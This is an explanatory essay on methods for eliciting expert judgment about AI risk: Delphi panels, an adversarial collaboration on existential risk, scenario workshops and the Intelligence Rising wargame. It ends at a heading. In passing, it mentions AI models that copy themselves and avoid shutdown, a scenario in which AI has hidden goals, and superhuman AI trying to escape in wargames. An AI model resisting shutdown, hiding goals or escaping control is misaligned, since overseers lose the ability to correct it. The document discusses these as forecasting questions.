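Splitting the question makes disagreements easier to find. Two experts whose totals differ tenfold may disagree only about the number of attackers, and the facilitator can focus the discussion there. But errors in the factors multiply, so if a panel sets all four 50% too high, the total will be about five times too high. The experts therefore give a range for each factor as well as a most likely value, and the researchers combine these by simulation. The result shows how uncertain the total is, provided the experts' ranges are wide enough. The researchers acknowledge that there is little data on actual damage from AI to check such models against.

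### How often Delphi improves accuracy

In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright reviewed the experimental evidence and counted how many studies found Delphi groups more accurate than the alternatives.

| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | No difference | Delphi worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain average of separate answers | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary group discussion | 5 | 2 | 1 |

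If Delphi were no better than averaging, it would win at least 12 of the 14 decided comparisons less than 1% of the time. If it were no better than ordinary discussion, it would win at least five of six comparisons about 11% of the time, so that result could be luck. The counts also don't show how large the improvements were.

Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods. In one such method, the nominal group technique, people write down their ideas alone, present them in turn, and then vote privately. This technique was more accurate than Delphi in two studies, less accurate in one, and not notably different in three others.

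In another study, groups whose leaders had learned to guide a discussion did better than Delphi groups. This is some of the most direct evidence in the review that a facilitator's skill matters, but it is only one study. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, says an effective facilitator can "dramatically increase" a Delphi's chance of success. That may be true, but the experiments don't establish it.

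Most of these experiments were very different from a panel of AI specialists, and none of the 27 studies followed the full classical procedure. Researchers often recruited students, and some asked about things like the diameters of planets or the tonnage of a material shipped from New York. Students on the same course know roughly the same things, so they have little to teach each other. Panels of experts tended to gain more from a Delphi than panels of novices did, which suggests that the student experiments underestimate the method.

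In other ways, testing the method on students may overstate how well it would work on AI risk. No student has a career or reputation invested in the diameter of Neptune, whereas an AI researcher may have defended the same view for ten years. The review gives good reason to expect a Delphi to help when panellists know different facts, but it is weak evidence about panellists who interpret the same facts differently.

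### Who changes their mind between rounds

A Delphi improves individual answers only if panellists who are far from the truth change their answers more than those who are close to it. According to the "theory of errors", this usually happens, because less knowledgeable panellists move towards the group's answer while better-informed ones keep their own.

Rowe and Wright tested the idea in *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting* (1996). Participants forecast economic and political events, then answered again after receiving the group's averages, other people's reasons, or no feedback. The results generally supported the idea. Accuracy improved even without feedback, so part of a Delphi's benefit comes from asking people to think again. It improved most among people who saw reasons. They were less likely to change their forecasts, but the changes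 they made tended to be improvements.

The evidence that less confident people also change their answers more is weaker. In the 2023 experiment by Bolger and colleagues, including Rowe and Wright, 252 online participants answered ten yes-or-no forecasting questions. They then saw 6 to 18 other answers with reasons, and two-thirds of these answers always contradicted their own. Participants' initial confidence had no clear effect on whether they switched. Those who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking switched more often.

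Even so, participants changed at most little more than one answer in ten, and the changes for the worse roughly cancelled out those for the better. Although the participants were not experts and yes-or-no questions don't allow a partial change of opinion, a facilitator should not assume that circulating contrary opinions will be enough, even with reasons attached. Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, recommend drawing out detailed reasoning and making sure that panellists evaluate all of it. They also warn that a confident panellist may gain influence because others mistake confidence for status.

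The choice of feedback can determine the result. Suppose five experts estimate the chance that a foreign state will steal a company's model weights by the end of 2028, and answer 2%, 3%, 5%, 20% and 40%. The expert who answered 40% has just investigated a break-in at one of the company's contractors and knows that the intruders copied passwords that still open the company's servers. None of the others know this. The table shows what could plausibly happen next.

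| | Five experts' estimates | Median | Gap between lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 2%, 3%, 5%, 20%, 40% | 5% | 38 points |
| Second round, after seeing only the median | 3%, 4%, 5%, 8%, 15% | 5% | 12 points |
| Second round, after seeing the reasons | 28%, 30%, 32%, 35%, 40% | 32% | 12 points |

If the facilitator shows only the median, the investigator learns that the others put the risk much lower, but not why. They may know about the break-in and have a reason to dismiss it, so it is sensible for the investigator to come down to 15%. Three of the others are already close to the median, so they have little reason to change their estimates. If the facilitator shares the reasons instead, the other four learn about the passwords and raise their estimates.

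In both cases, the gap between the lowest and highest estimates shrinks to 12 points, so the panel looks equally united. But in the first case, the panel has lost its most important piece of information. The theory of errors fails here because the best-informed person is the one furthest from the median. Even a bare summary can put considerable pressure on participants. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports substantial social influence in an experiment where participants saw only summaries of each other's answers.

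Sharing reasons also helps if the investigator is wrong. Another panellist may know that the company changed its passwords last month, which would give the investigator a good reason to lower the estimate. If client confidentiality or a security clearance prevents the investigator from explaining, the facilitator could ask what the investigator is free to say, such as that a recent incident makes theft more likely, and publish the result with and without that estimate.

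### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

In the 2022 persuasion tournament, months of argument barely changed either side's views on AI risk. Some readers suspected this was because participants had not spent enough time on the question, or because superforecasters had never properly understood the case for worry. The Forecasting Research Institute tested these explanations in April and May 2023 with a smaller group and much more support. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

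The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree try to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, suggested some of them. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which the population stayed below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

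The sceptics began by reading essays on why AI might be dangerous. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might explain the disagreement. Moderators ran about 35 of these one-hour calls. They also started discussions on an online forum and stepped in when a few exchanges became combative. Most of the sceptics attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

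| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The medians moved slightly closer, but the discussions probably account for only part of that. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited the political and public response to AI, since GPT-4 had just come out and regulators were starting to react. Only one mentioned a new argument about the past, having learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared.

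The project was more successful at finding out what the disagreement was about. The two groups gave almost the same probability that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic didn't expect this until 2450. When the question covered the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a halving of the population or very low well-being, the median probability was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned. Many sceptics did not think the risk was negligible, and one considered even 1% high.

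The researchers also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers they expected to change people's estimates. In their example of a fairly good crux, a participant starts with an estimate of 25% and sees a 20% chance that a reassuring event will happen. The estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, tried 33 of them in ten-minute forecasts, and studied four in depth.

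One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics wanted to see such abilities demonstrated, while the concerned participants would be reassured if years passed without that happening. Even so, resolving this crux would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

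Rosenberg and colleagues see moderate evidence that poor understanding did not cause the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. One reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project was less impressed, because the sceptics' account of the concerned position left out the concerned group's first point, that survival requires many things to go right.

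A lack of trust may also have been an obstacle. *Group-based judgmental forecasting* (Wright and Rowe, 2011) concludes that people are least likely to accept advice from someone who seems to be self-interested and to have different values. In the 2023 project, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. An organiser who wants an argument to get a fair hearing might therefore ask someone from the listeners' own side to present it.

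The project had no comparison group without moderators, so it can't show how much difference they made. It also isn't typical, since the researchers chose people because they disagreed strongly. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. On this evidence, an organiser could reasonably pay for skilled moderation to find out why experts disagree and what they should watch for, but should not count on it to produce an agreed number.

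### A misreported question in LEAP

A mistake in how organisers word or report a question affects every answer to it, however good the experts are. In 2025 the LEAP survey asked panellists about slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid one, AI outperforms any human software engineer and writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, among other things. Some parts of a scenario may come true and others not, so it is hard to say whether it has happened. The organisers therefore asked what percentage of the panel would say in December 2030 that each scenario was the closest to reality. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute at first misreported as the chance that the scenario would happen.

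Readers noticed two problems. The scenario closest to reality may not come true in full, and a share of the vote is not a probability. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 95% sure that the candidate will win.

When panellists are asked what share of the panel will choose the rapid scenario as the closest match, they can give the same answer despite very different levels of certainty about AI progress. One panellist might be certain that the rapid scenario will be the closest match but expect 40% of the panel to disagree, and so should answer 60%. Another might be very unsure, seeing a 60% chance that the whole panel will choose the rapid scenario and a 40% chance that nobody will. If this panellist gives an average, the answer is also 60%.

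The institute corrected its report, which now describes how experts expect the panel to vote. But nobody can work out the experts' probabilities from those answers, and recruiting more or better experts would not have helped. A short pilot might have helped, with the facilitator asking five people to answer the question and then explain in their own words what their number meant. The organisers could also have asked for the probability that more panellists would choose the rapid scenario than either of the others. That question should have a clear answer in 2030, and the replies would be probabilities.

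### Signs of poor facilitation in a published report

Readers of a finished elicitation rarely see the facilitation, but they can check for some common failures. Khodyakov and colleagues' manual includes a checklist for judging published Delphi studies. For AI risk, a reader can start with the definitions. If a report gives a 10% chance of "loss of control" or "catastrophe" by 2030, two people who disagree about AI should be able to agree that year on whether it had happened. If they couldn't, the panellists were probably answering different questions. The report should print the exact wording the panellists saw, since a paraphrase can hide the kind of error that LEAP made.

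Another bad sign is a report that gives estimates without reasons. In the example of the stolen weights, a reader who sees only the five final estimates cannot tell whether the panel heard about the passwords. The report should at least explain the highest and lowest estimates. If those explanations are missing, the facilitator may never have asked for them.

Readers should also be wary of a report that treats consensus as proof of success. Consensus is only one of four purposes of a Delphi that Niederberger and Spranger describe, along with gathering ideas, making predictions and mapping experts' opinions. Consensus makes sense for a medical guideline, because doctors need one set of instructions, but when experts estimate the probability of a catastrophe, pressure to agree can hide real uncertainty. In one study in the 2014 summary, panellists changed their answers to fit the group without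 really changing their opinions.

Finally, the report should give the number of people in each round, the first and last estimates, and the reasons for any large shifts. Many published Delphi studies leave out such basic information. Niederberger and Spranger cite a review of 100 health studies, of which only 65 explained how the organisers had chosen the experts, and another of 48 medical studies, of which fewer reported the number of invited experts with each round. By contrast, Rosenberg and colleagues published every participant's estimates from before and after the 2023 adversarial collaboration, with the reasons for each change where participants gave them. Without that record, a reader could easily have credited the moderators with the whole fall from 25% to 20%.

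## Writing and discussing scenarios

Participants in a scenario workshop describe several ways the future could go, then ask how well a plan would work in each. This method suits questions with too few comparable past cases to check a panel's numerical estimates. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) describes the futurist Herman Kahn's view that scenarios could supply "ersatz experience" of an unprecedented situation, such as the arrival of nuclear weapons. But people who spend a day working through a vivid scenario may come to think it likely.

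### From driving forces to a tested plan

Suppose a government must decide how much to spend over the next five years on protecting the weights of its companies' AI models. The participants first list driving forces, the trends and possible events that could change the answer. A common checklist has six headings: political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental. On their own, AI researchers might list mostly technical forces, so the facilitator uses the headings to draw out the others. The specialists contribute forces that outsiders would miss, such as how quickly models that anyone can download are catching up with the best ones.

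Participants then place each force on a grid according to how much it matters and how uncertain it is. *Definitions of 12 Essential Futures Tools and the Scenario Planning Framework* uses the term "critical uncertainties" for the forces that score high on both. Forces that matter but are predictable go into every scenario. Subject knowledge is especially valuable at this step, but errors in it are also especially harmful. Both specialists and generalists expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and a 2022 workshop that classed slow progress as predictable would have produced four scenarios that all underestimated the pace. The facilitator can reduce this risk by having everyone place the forces privately first and then asking about the ones they placed differently.

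The simplest way to build contrasting stories is to choose two critical uncertainties and combine their extremes, which gives four futures. The UK's Government Office for Science publishes a facilitator's worksheet for this method, *Scenarios* (2024). For the security plan, the two uncertainties could be whether the best models stay well ahead of the downloadable ones and whether the United States and China cooperate on AI security. A small group writes each story, explaining how the world gets there from today, and a specialist should check that each step is possible. The facilitator has to stop the participants from treating one story as a prediction and neglecting the other three.

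Finally, participants test the plan. Guarding weights achieves little if downloadable models are nearly as good as the secret ones, but it could be very valuable if the lead is large and the two countries are hostile. The Asian Productivity Organization's *Strategic Foresight Scenario Planning* (2021), a training manual, follows storytelling with implications, options and indicators. Indicators are early signs of which future is arriving, and an obvious one here would be the gap between secret and downloadable models. Someone who has run a security programme is useful at this stage even if they know little about AI, because they know how long each measure takes to put in place.

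### Experiments on scenarios and judgment

Companies and governments have used scenarios for decades, but there is little experimental evidence that scenarios help. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) found only three earlier experiments on how scenarios affect managers' judgment, all with students as participants. It also cites a field study that linked scenario planning to higher profits, but stronger companies may be more likely to use it.

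People have hoped that scenarios reduce overconfidence. Schoemaker (1993) had MBA students choose a business issue and forecast figures such as market share or profit margin, giving a range for each. After using scenarios, the students gave wider ranges. This is encouraging because people's ranges are usually too narrow, but the study had no control group, so answering a second time might have had the same effect. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning*, Schoemaker also found that asking people to think of reasons for extreme outcomes could narrow their ranges, because they did not believe the reasons they came up with. A facilitator who asks for the wildest possible future may therefore make participants more certain.

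*Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (Kuhn and Sniezek, 1996) found the opposite with 186 psychology undergraduates. The students read one scenario, two or none, then forecast quantities such as world population over the next fifty years. Those who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than those who read none, and reading two did not reduce the effect. This experiment had a control group, but the undergraduates also knew less about world population than the MBA students knew about their chosen business issues, which might also explain the difference.

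*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment on framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, such as "90% survive" and "10% die". Among 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced this bias and improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. But the students rated the quality of their own decisions, and workshop participants may rate a bad decision highly.

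Phadnis and colleagues ran three one-day workshops with professionals for US transport agencies that were planning roads, ports and railways for the next 30 years. The agencies invited company owners, transport executives, government planners and others for their knowledge of the region or the business. Each participant answered a questionnaire beforehand and then joined a group of 10 to 15 people working on one scenario. The researchers assigned the groups at random, while making sure each had a similar mix of employers.

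In the morning, each group watched a video set in its scenario and discussed what the region would need. Participants then used poker chips to divide 100 points among the proposed investments, and vetoed one to three they thought wasteful. The facilitator counted the votes, asked for reasons, and let people change their minds. In the afternoon, the groups compared results to find investments that were useful in most scenarios and wasteful in none.

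The scenarios did not make these experts more or less confident overall. At the second workshop, held at a port, average confidence was 81.1% before and 81.4% after. But participants changed their recommendation or their confidence in 55% of cases at the first workshop and 69% at the second. Without a control group, we can't tell how many of those answers would have changed anyway when people saw the same question again a few days later.

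Working on a single scenario pushed people towards investments that suited it. At the port, 63% of the changes concerning investments useful in a group's scenario were favourable, compared with 47% of all changes. For investments that the group thought wasteful, 69% of the changes were unfavourable, compared with 53% overall. The participants' own votes decided which investments counted as useful, so some of this pattern is circular. If the effect is real, their advice depended partly on which scenario they happened to get, even though a scenario contains no evidence about what will happen. Similarly, officials who spend two hours on a tabletop exercise built on one scenario, such as a stolen model, may leave more enthusiastic about whatever would have helped in that case.

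People who were already certain changed about 36% of their answers after working on one scenario, compared with roughly 70% for less confident people at the first workshop. An organiser therefore can't count on one scenario to change a senior specialist's fixed view of AI.

The best evidence of a benefit comes from the third workshop, at a federal agency, where 27 experts chose between committing money to specific projects and more flexible ways of spending it. The share of answers favouring the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50% after participants considered all the scenarios. Flexibility is often sensible when nobody knows what AI will be able to do in five years. However, the questionnaire pointed out how flexible each option was, so some participants may have guessed which answer the exercise favoured. Every group had a facilitator, so the results can't show how much facilitation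 contributed.

### How scenarios misled Tetlock's open-minded experts

Tetlock tested scenarios on some of the political experts whose forecasts he had been scoring. He asked them about Japan's economy and, around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, about the possible break-up of Canada. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of Tetlock's book, describes the Canadian exercise. Experts first gave probabilities for the basic outcomes, and these added up to 100%, as they should. They then considered more detailed paths, which combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and degrees of bitterness. Their probabilities for these paths added up to 158% on average.

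The "foxes", the flexible thinkers who had been the better forecasters, did worst, with an average total of 209%. LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter summary of the book, reports that the inflation was also greater for specialists than for experts from other fields, and for stories of change than for stories of continuity. The economics site Econlib (2006) reports that foxes working on their own subject were the most affected. They knew enough to see how each story could happen and were open-minded enough to take it seriously. Hedgehogs, the experts with one big theory, dismissed the stories that did not fit it, and their accuracy stayed about the same.

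AI risk workshops come close to the conditions in which Tetlock found the largest errors, because organisers have good reason to invite open-minded specialists and nearly all the stories are about dramatic change. His evidence comes from only two subjects, and LeCompte calls the evidence of harm to accuracy limited. Even so, this evidence is a good reason not to collect probabilities straight after a scenario discussion.

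A randomised test from the Good Judgment Project was more favourable. In its first year, some forecasters received 45 minutes of scenario training instead of probability training. The course taught them to imagine more possible futures, but also warned them against predicting too much change and giving probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Mellers and colleagues found that these forecasters were more accurate than untrained ones, though less accurate than those given probability training. The benefit came mostly in the first week after a question opened, when teams' average error score was 0.42 without training, 0.36 with scenario training and 0.35 with probability training. During two weeks midway between a question's opening and closing, scenario-trained and untrained teams both scored 0.33. Thinking in scenarios evidently need not make forecasts less accurate, at least when people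 know about the usual mistakes. No group took the course without the warnings, so the warnings' effect is unknown.

### Why a longer story seems more likely

Consider a story with five steps. A company builds a model that can do most of its research. A foreign state copies the weights. The company's government takes over its security, and the foreign state, fearing that it will be shut out for good, hurries its copy into use without safeguards. The copy then causes a long power cut. Suppose each step has a 70% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is

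0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

or about 17%. A sixth step at 70% would reduce it to 12%.

Readers tend to find a scenario more likely when it has more detail. "An AI model causes a long power cut" sounds far-fetched by itself, but the five-step version explains how it could happen, with each event causing the next. Psychologists use the term conjunction error, or conjunction fallacy, for judging a combination of events more likely than one of those events alone. The five-step version can't be more likely, because every future that contains all five steps also contains the power cut.

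In Tetlock's exercise, experts considered many paths to the break-up of Canada, each with its own details. Tetlock wrote that "the images are vivid, the plotlines plausible". Experts who judged each path by how easily they could picture it gave every path too high a probability, and the probabilities added up to more than 100%.

Schoemaker thought this error could be useful. Planners often ignore futures they find hard to imagine, and a detailed story makes them pay attention, so one bias can offset another. This is a reasonable argument for writing detailed scenarios, as long as nobody assumes a scenario is likely because it is vivid.

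### Making probabilities add up to 100%

If a sponsor insists on probabilities, the facilitator should make them add up to 100%. Dividing every figure by the total does this, but it can leave a large error in place. Suppose a group estimates whether and how a company's model weights will first be stolen by the end of 2028. Before discussing any scenarios, the group gives theft a 20% chance, split evenly among four routes. After the group spends an hour discussing each route, all four seem much more likely.

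| | Before the stories | After the stories | Divided by the total | Original 20% shared out again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 80% | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Employee | 5% | 20% | 12.5% | 9% |
| Remote break-in | 5% | 20% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Supplier | 5% | 20% | 12.5% | 3% |
| Any other route | 5% | 20% | 12.5% | 2% |
| Total | 100% | 160% | 100% | 100% |

Dividing by 1.6 makes the probabilities add up to 100%, but it leaves the chance of theft at 50%, up from 20%, although the group has learned nothing new. Collins reports that something similar happened to Tetlock's foxes. When they adjusted their figures to add up to 100%, they did not return to their original forecasts, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

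A better approach is to set the total first. Before anyone reads a story, participants privately write down the chance of theft by any route, starting from past cases if there are any. After the discussion, they divide that figure among the routes, as in the last column. Anyone who wants to raise the total has to name a fact that justifies the increase, such as a recent break-in at a supplier. The facilitator can enforce this rule without knowing much about security, but a specialist has to judge whether the new fact is important. This order follows from Tetlock's results, though he did not test it.

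Probabilities assigned to a set of scenarios can meaningfully total 100% only if the scenarios exclude each other and cover everything that could happen. Most sets do neither, because the writers choose scenarios for contrast. In that case, the facilitator should either leave out probabilities or turn the scenarios into separate questions for an elicitation.

### The UK government's scenarios for 2030

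The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is a recent example with a published method. The office wrote its five scenarios with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Experts from government, universities and industry took part. The office started from critical uncertainties in five areas: AI's capability, who has access to it, its safety, how widely people adopt it, and geopolitics. It defined an axis for each uncertainty, with an extreme at either end.

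Even with one axis per area, the extremes can combine in 32 ways, far too many for officials to discuss. Somebody has to choose a few that are possible and different enough to be useful, which takes subject knowledge. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes a similar process for its AI scenarios. It used morphological analysis, a systematic way of listing combinations and removing inconsistent ones, and consulted a group of experts in a process inspired by the Delphi method. It does not claim that others could repeat the procedure and get the same scenarios.

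Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) summarises the British scenarios, which range from a "slow burn", in which legal and social limits hold AI back and the economy gains little, to AI that outperforms experts at virtually all mental work from 2029. Only the last scenario has AI this capable, and there the AI also has hidden goals, the United States and China are in an arms race, and safety has become a low priority. If a department's plan fails in that scenario, the department can't tell whether the AI's ability, its hidden goals or the arms race caused the failure. A facilitator could run the discussion twice, the second time with equally capable AI that reliably follows instructions.

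The office had consulted more than 70 outside experts from industry, universities and policymaking on an earlier set of scenarios, written in 2023, and an accompanying paper on future risks. It admitted that the experts had reviewed the scenarios quickly, in time for the AI Safety Summit that November, and might have missed some evidence. Such a review can catch an impossible step in a scenario but can't show that the scenario is likely. Even 70 reviewers may all overlook an assumption they share.

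The two sets also serve somewhat different purposes. The office left new government action out of the 2023 stories so that officials could test policies against them, which made all of them difficult futures. The 2026 set includes a story in which allied countries agree on safety standards and the economy booms. Departments can use it for "backcasting", which the office recommends and which means choosing a desirable future and working backwards to the steps that would lead to it. But the story is a poor test of whether to propose safety standards, because governments in it have already agreed on them.

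Departments can use these scenarios without a panel of AI experts, because specialists have already put their knowledge into the text. The office suggests that officials ask how they would meet their objectives in each future, where their plan would fail, and what they could measure to see which future was approaching. A health department's workshop would mainly need people who know hospitals and a facilitator who keeps them on those questions. It should also include one AI specialist, who can say whether proposed changes to the scenario are technically possible.

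### Stories that are also forecasts

The UK government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, writes that the office's five scenarios "are not predictions" and that the real future may mix elements of all of them. It is therefore fairer to judge the scenarios by whether they led a department to notice a weakness or change a plan, and whether events soon moved outside the range they covered, than by whether any of them comes true. The office replaced its first set within three years because AI and world politics had changed so much.

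Game designers have also used *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the arrival of superhuman AI. It is different because its authors offered it as their best guess at the time, so readers can reasonably compare its dates and events with what happens. Even the most likely story can be unlikely as a whole, like the five-step story with a 17% chance, so one wrong detail does not discredit the rest. The authors' separate forecasts for particular events are easier to score.

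Workshop organisers should tell participants whether a scenario is a forecast or is meant to widen their thinking. A scenario meant to widen thinking doesn't have to be probable, so if a specialist objects that it is improbable, the facilitator should ask instead whether it is possible and how the plan would deal with it. If the scenario is a forecast, the group should consider the objection fully, and the organiser should ask the specialist to estimate the probability.

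## Choosing who designs a wargame and rules on its moves

Specialists can check each step of a written scenario before anyone else reads it. In a wargame the players keep changing the story, so somebody has to decide during the session what happens next. That person can affect the result more than any player. The designer can too, by deciding months earlier which teams exist, what they can do and how fast AI improves.

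### Four ways to resolve a move

If one team tries to steal the weights of another team's AI model, an organiser can use fixed rules, dice, argument among the players, or an adjudicator's judgment to decide whether the theft succeeds.

Under fixed rules, the designer works out in advance what each type of move does. For example, an attacker with a cyber score of 6 might always beat a defender with a score of 4. The same move has the same effect in every session, and anyone can read the rules and object to them. But players can only make moves that the designer thought of, so they can't bribe an engineer if no rule covers it.

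Dice add luck to a wargame. If a theft has a one-in-three chance of success, players can't count on it, and repeated games will turn out differently. But someone still has to choose those odds, and rolling dice can make that person's guess look more objective than it is.

In many matrix games, the players argue about whether a move would succeed. If one team attempts a theft, for example, it gives reasons why the theft would work, the others give reasons why it wouldn't, and an umpire or a vote decides, often with a roll of the dice. This uses everyone's knowledge, but it favours persuasive speakers, and the victims have an interest in the theft failing. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* uses "matrix game" somewhat differently, for games in which a table helps to score each action by the resources behind it.

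An adjudicator can also decide outcomes using their own judgment, an approach Prussian officers argued about in the nineteenth century. Their early wargames used dice and casualty tables, which were slow and could not cover everything. In 1876 Julius von Verdy du Vernois proposed letting an experienced officer rule on most moves instead, which made sense because such officers had seen real battles.

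Some exercises need few rulings. In a "decision game", players respond to a prompt and explain their choices, and nobody has to rule on whether those choices would have worked. RAND's "Day After" exercises are similar in that they end with players advising the president on how to respond.

Open-ended AI games depend heavily on the adjudicator's judgment because players may try anything and no rulebook can cover all their moves. Armies can test how far a gun fires, but designers have no comparable data on what happens when a government seizes an AI company or a superhuman AI tries to escape. No adjudicator has had the practice and feedback with such events that Kahneman and Klein think reliable intuition requires. An adjudicator who believes that governments act slowly will tend to rule that a new law takes two years to have any effect. Governments will then look slow in that game, and readers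 of the final report could easily mistake this for something the players revealed.

### Intelligence Rising

The designers of Intelligence Rising have been unusually open about this problem. The game began in 2017 as an unstructured role-play and gained rules at a design workshop in Oxford in 2019. Three researchers who had helped design it, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. They wrote *Strategic Insights* with Alexander Saeri, who had not run any of those games.

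Players form four teams, usually the US and Chinese governments and one technology company from each country. In each turn, which covers two years, a team chooses two "policy actions", which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among AI projects. A "technology tree" shows which advances make others possible. Teams commit to their moves without seeing anyone else's and can keep some secret. The facilitator then resolves all the moves together. Scores track each team's budget, military strength ("hard power"), influence ("soft power") and hacking ability ("cyber power").

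*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a briefing for players, describes two ways to win. A team can build a lead of three points in one of its four scores and hold it for a full turn, or it can safely develop a transformative AI. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if any team develops such an AI without enough safety work. The facilitator resolves actions by rolling several six-sided dice, and each 5 or 6 counts as a success.

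The game therefore has fixed rules for research and dice for luck, but the facilitator has to judge policy actions, which make up most of the players' decisions. Four teams with two actions each require eight rulings in a round of about 30 minutes. If players spend half of that time planning and negotiating, the facilitator has less than two minutes for each ruling. A game of four to six rounds needs 32 to 48 rulings, on subjects from machine learning to the defence of Taiwan. The facilitators' doctorates are in the history and philosophy of science, computer science, and management information systems. These are useful backgrounds for a game about AI, but none is in international relations, which is about half of the game.

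### How the facilitators shaped the results

*Strategic Insights* acknowledges that the game's scenarios "rely on the background knowledge of the facilitators". It adds that the three facilitators, who also designed the game, were "both explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". They also differed slightly in, for example, how they handled a government's attempt to nationalise a company and how they decided how safe an advanced AI was. The safety decision matters a great deal because a final roll for safety often determines whether humanity survives. The facilitators regularly compared notes, so their agreement on a pattern is weaker evidence than three independent observations would be.

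Some of the patterns they report come partly from their own decisions:

| Reported pattern | What the designers or facilitators had decided |
|---|---|
| Nationalising AI companies is easier in China than in the United States | US attempts had to pass extra checks, which represented opposition in Congress or in court |
| Companies develop AI faster than governments can respond | Companies would race ahead unless governments took early action |
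| Theft of model weights or research secrets is very common | Facilitators judged whether each attempt worked |
| No team delays deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns | In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team that choice |

The designers and facilitators put the assumptions in the first two rows into the game, so the game provides no new evidence for them. The assumptions may well be right. A US government that tried to seize Microsoft, for example, would surely face lawsuits. The last row is more informative, because the players could have chosen differently and never did. Even that result depends partly on the rules, which reward a team for developing the technology, and on the fact that the team faces no real-life consequences if the world ends in the game.

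The facilitators also report that running the games greatly increased their fear of a war over AI. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a news report on the game, lists this pattern among the developers' findings. The players chose to attack, but the facilitators had influenced how far behind the players were, what they knew about their rival and how well earlier attacks had worked. Someone who has run 20 games has helped shape the outcomes of all 20, and could become more confident in their own assumptions without learning anything new.

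Records could have helped to separate the players' choices from the facilitators' rulings. The facilitators were supposed to complete a form after each game, but they did so for only 17 of the 43. They also wrote a report for the client after about a quarter of the games. For many of the others they had to rely on memory, which probably favours dramatic endings. The form covered the main events and eleven themes, such as espionage and military threats, but *Strategic Insights* does not mention a space for the reasons behind a ruling. The study did handle the facilitators' recollections sensibly, by having each facilitator list observations alone before they grouped the lists in a session led by Saeri.

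### A pace of progress that was faster than the designers expected

In 2019 the designers of Intelligence Rising made AI progress in the game faster than their own median forecasts. They wanted players to feel how quickly things could change, and a shorter story also kept world politics familiar. By 2024 the faster path had proved closer to reality than their forecasts.

This is only one case, and a designer who always assumed the fastest progress would sometimes be badly wrong. But specialists and generalists have both repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve, so a designer has good reason to run a game at more than one speed of AI progress.

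The designers did less well in choosing which companies to include. They concentrated on giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, choosing Microsoft largely because it had invested in OpenAI. New startups appeared only as occasional shocks, but by 2024 the designers thought that small startups were producing the most innovative AI. They had tried adding other teams in early versions, but those without advanced AI research or power over the companies had little effect on the outcome. That may be true of the real world, or it may result from the game's rules, which give most of the important moves to whoever controls research.

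Designing a game like this takes several kinds of knowledge. *Intelligence Rising*, a web page by CSER, the Cambridge research centre where Avin works, lists specialists in AI research, AI governance, risk communication and game design on the team. An organiser with a smaller budget could have one person write the rules and pay a few specialists for a day each to look for flaws. A security engineer might ask why stealing weights takes only one action, and an investor might ask why there are no startups.

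### Who played, and how well they played their parts

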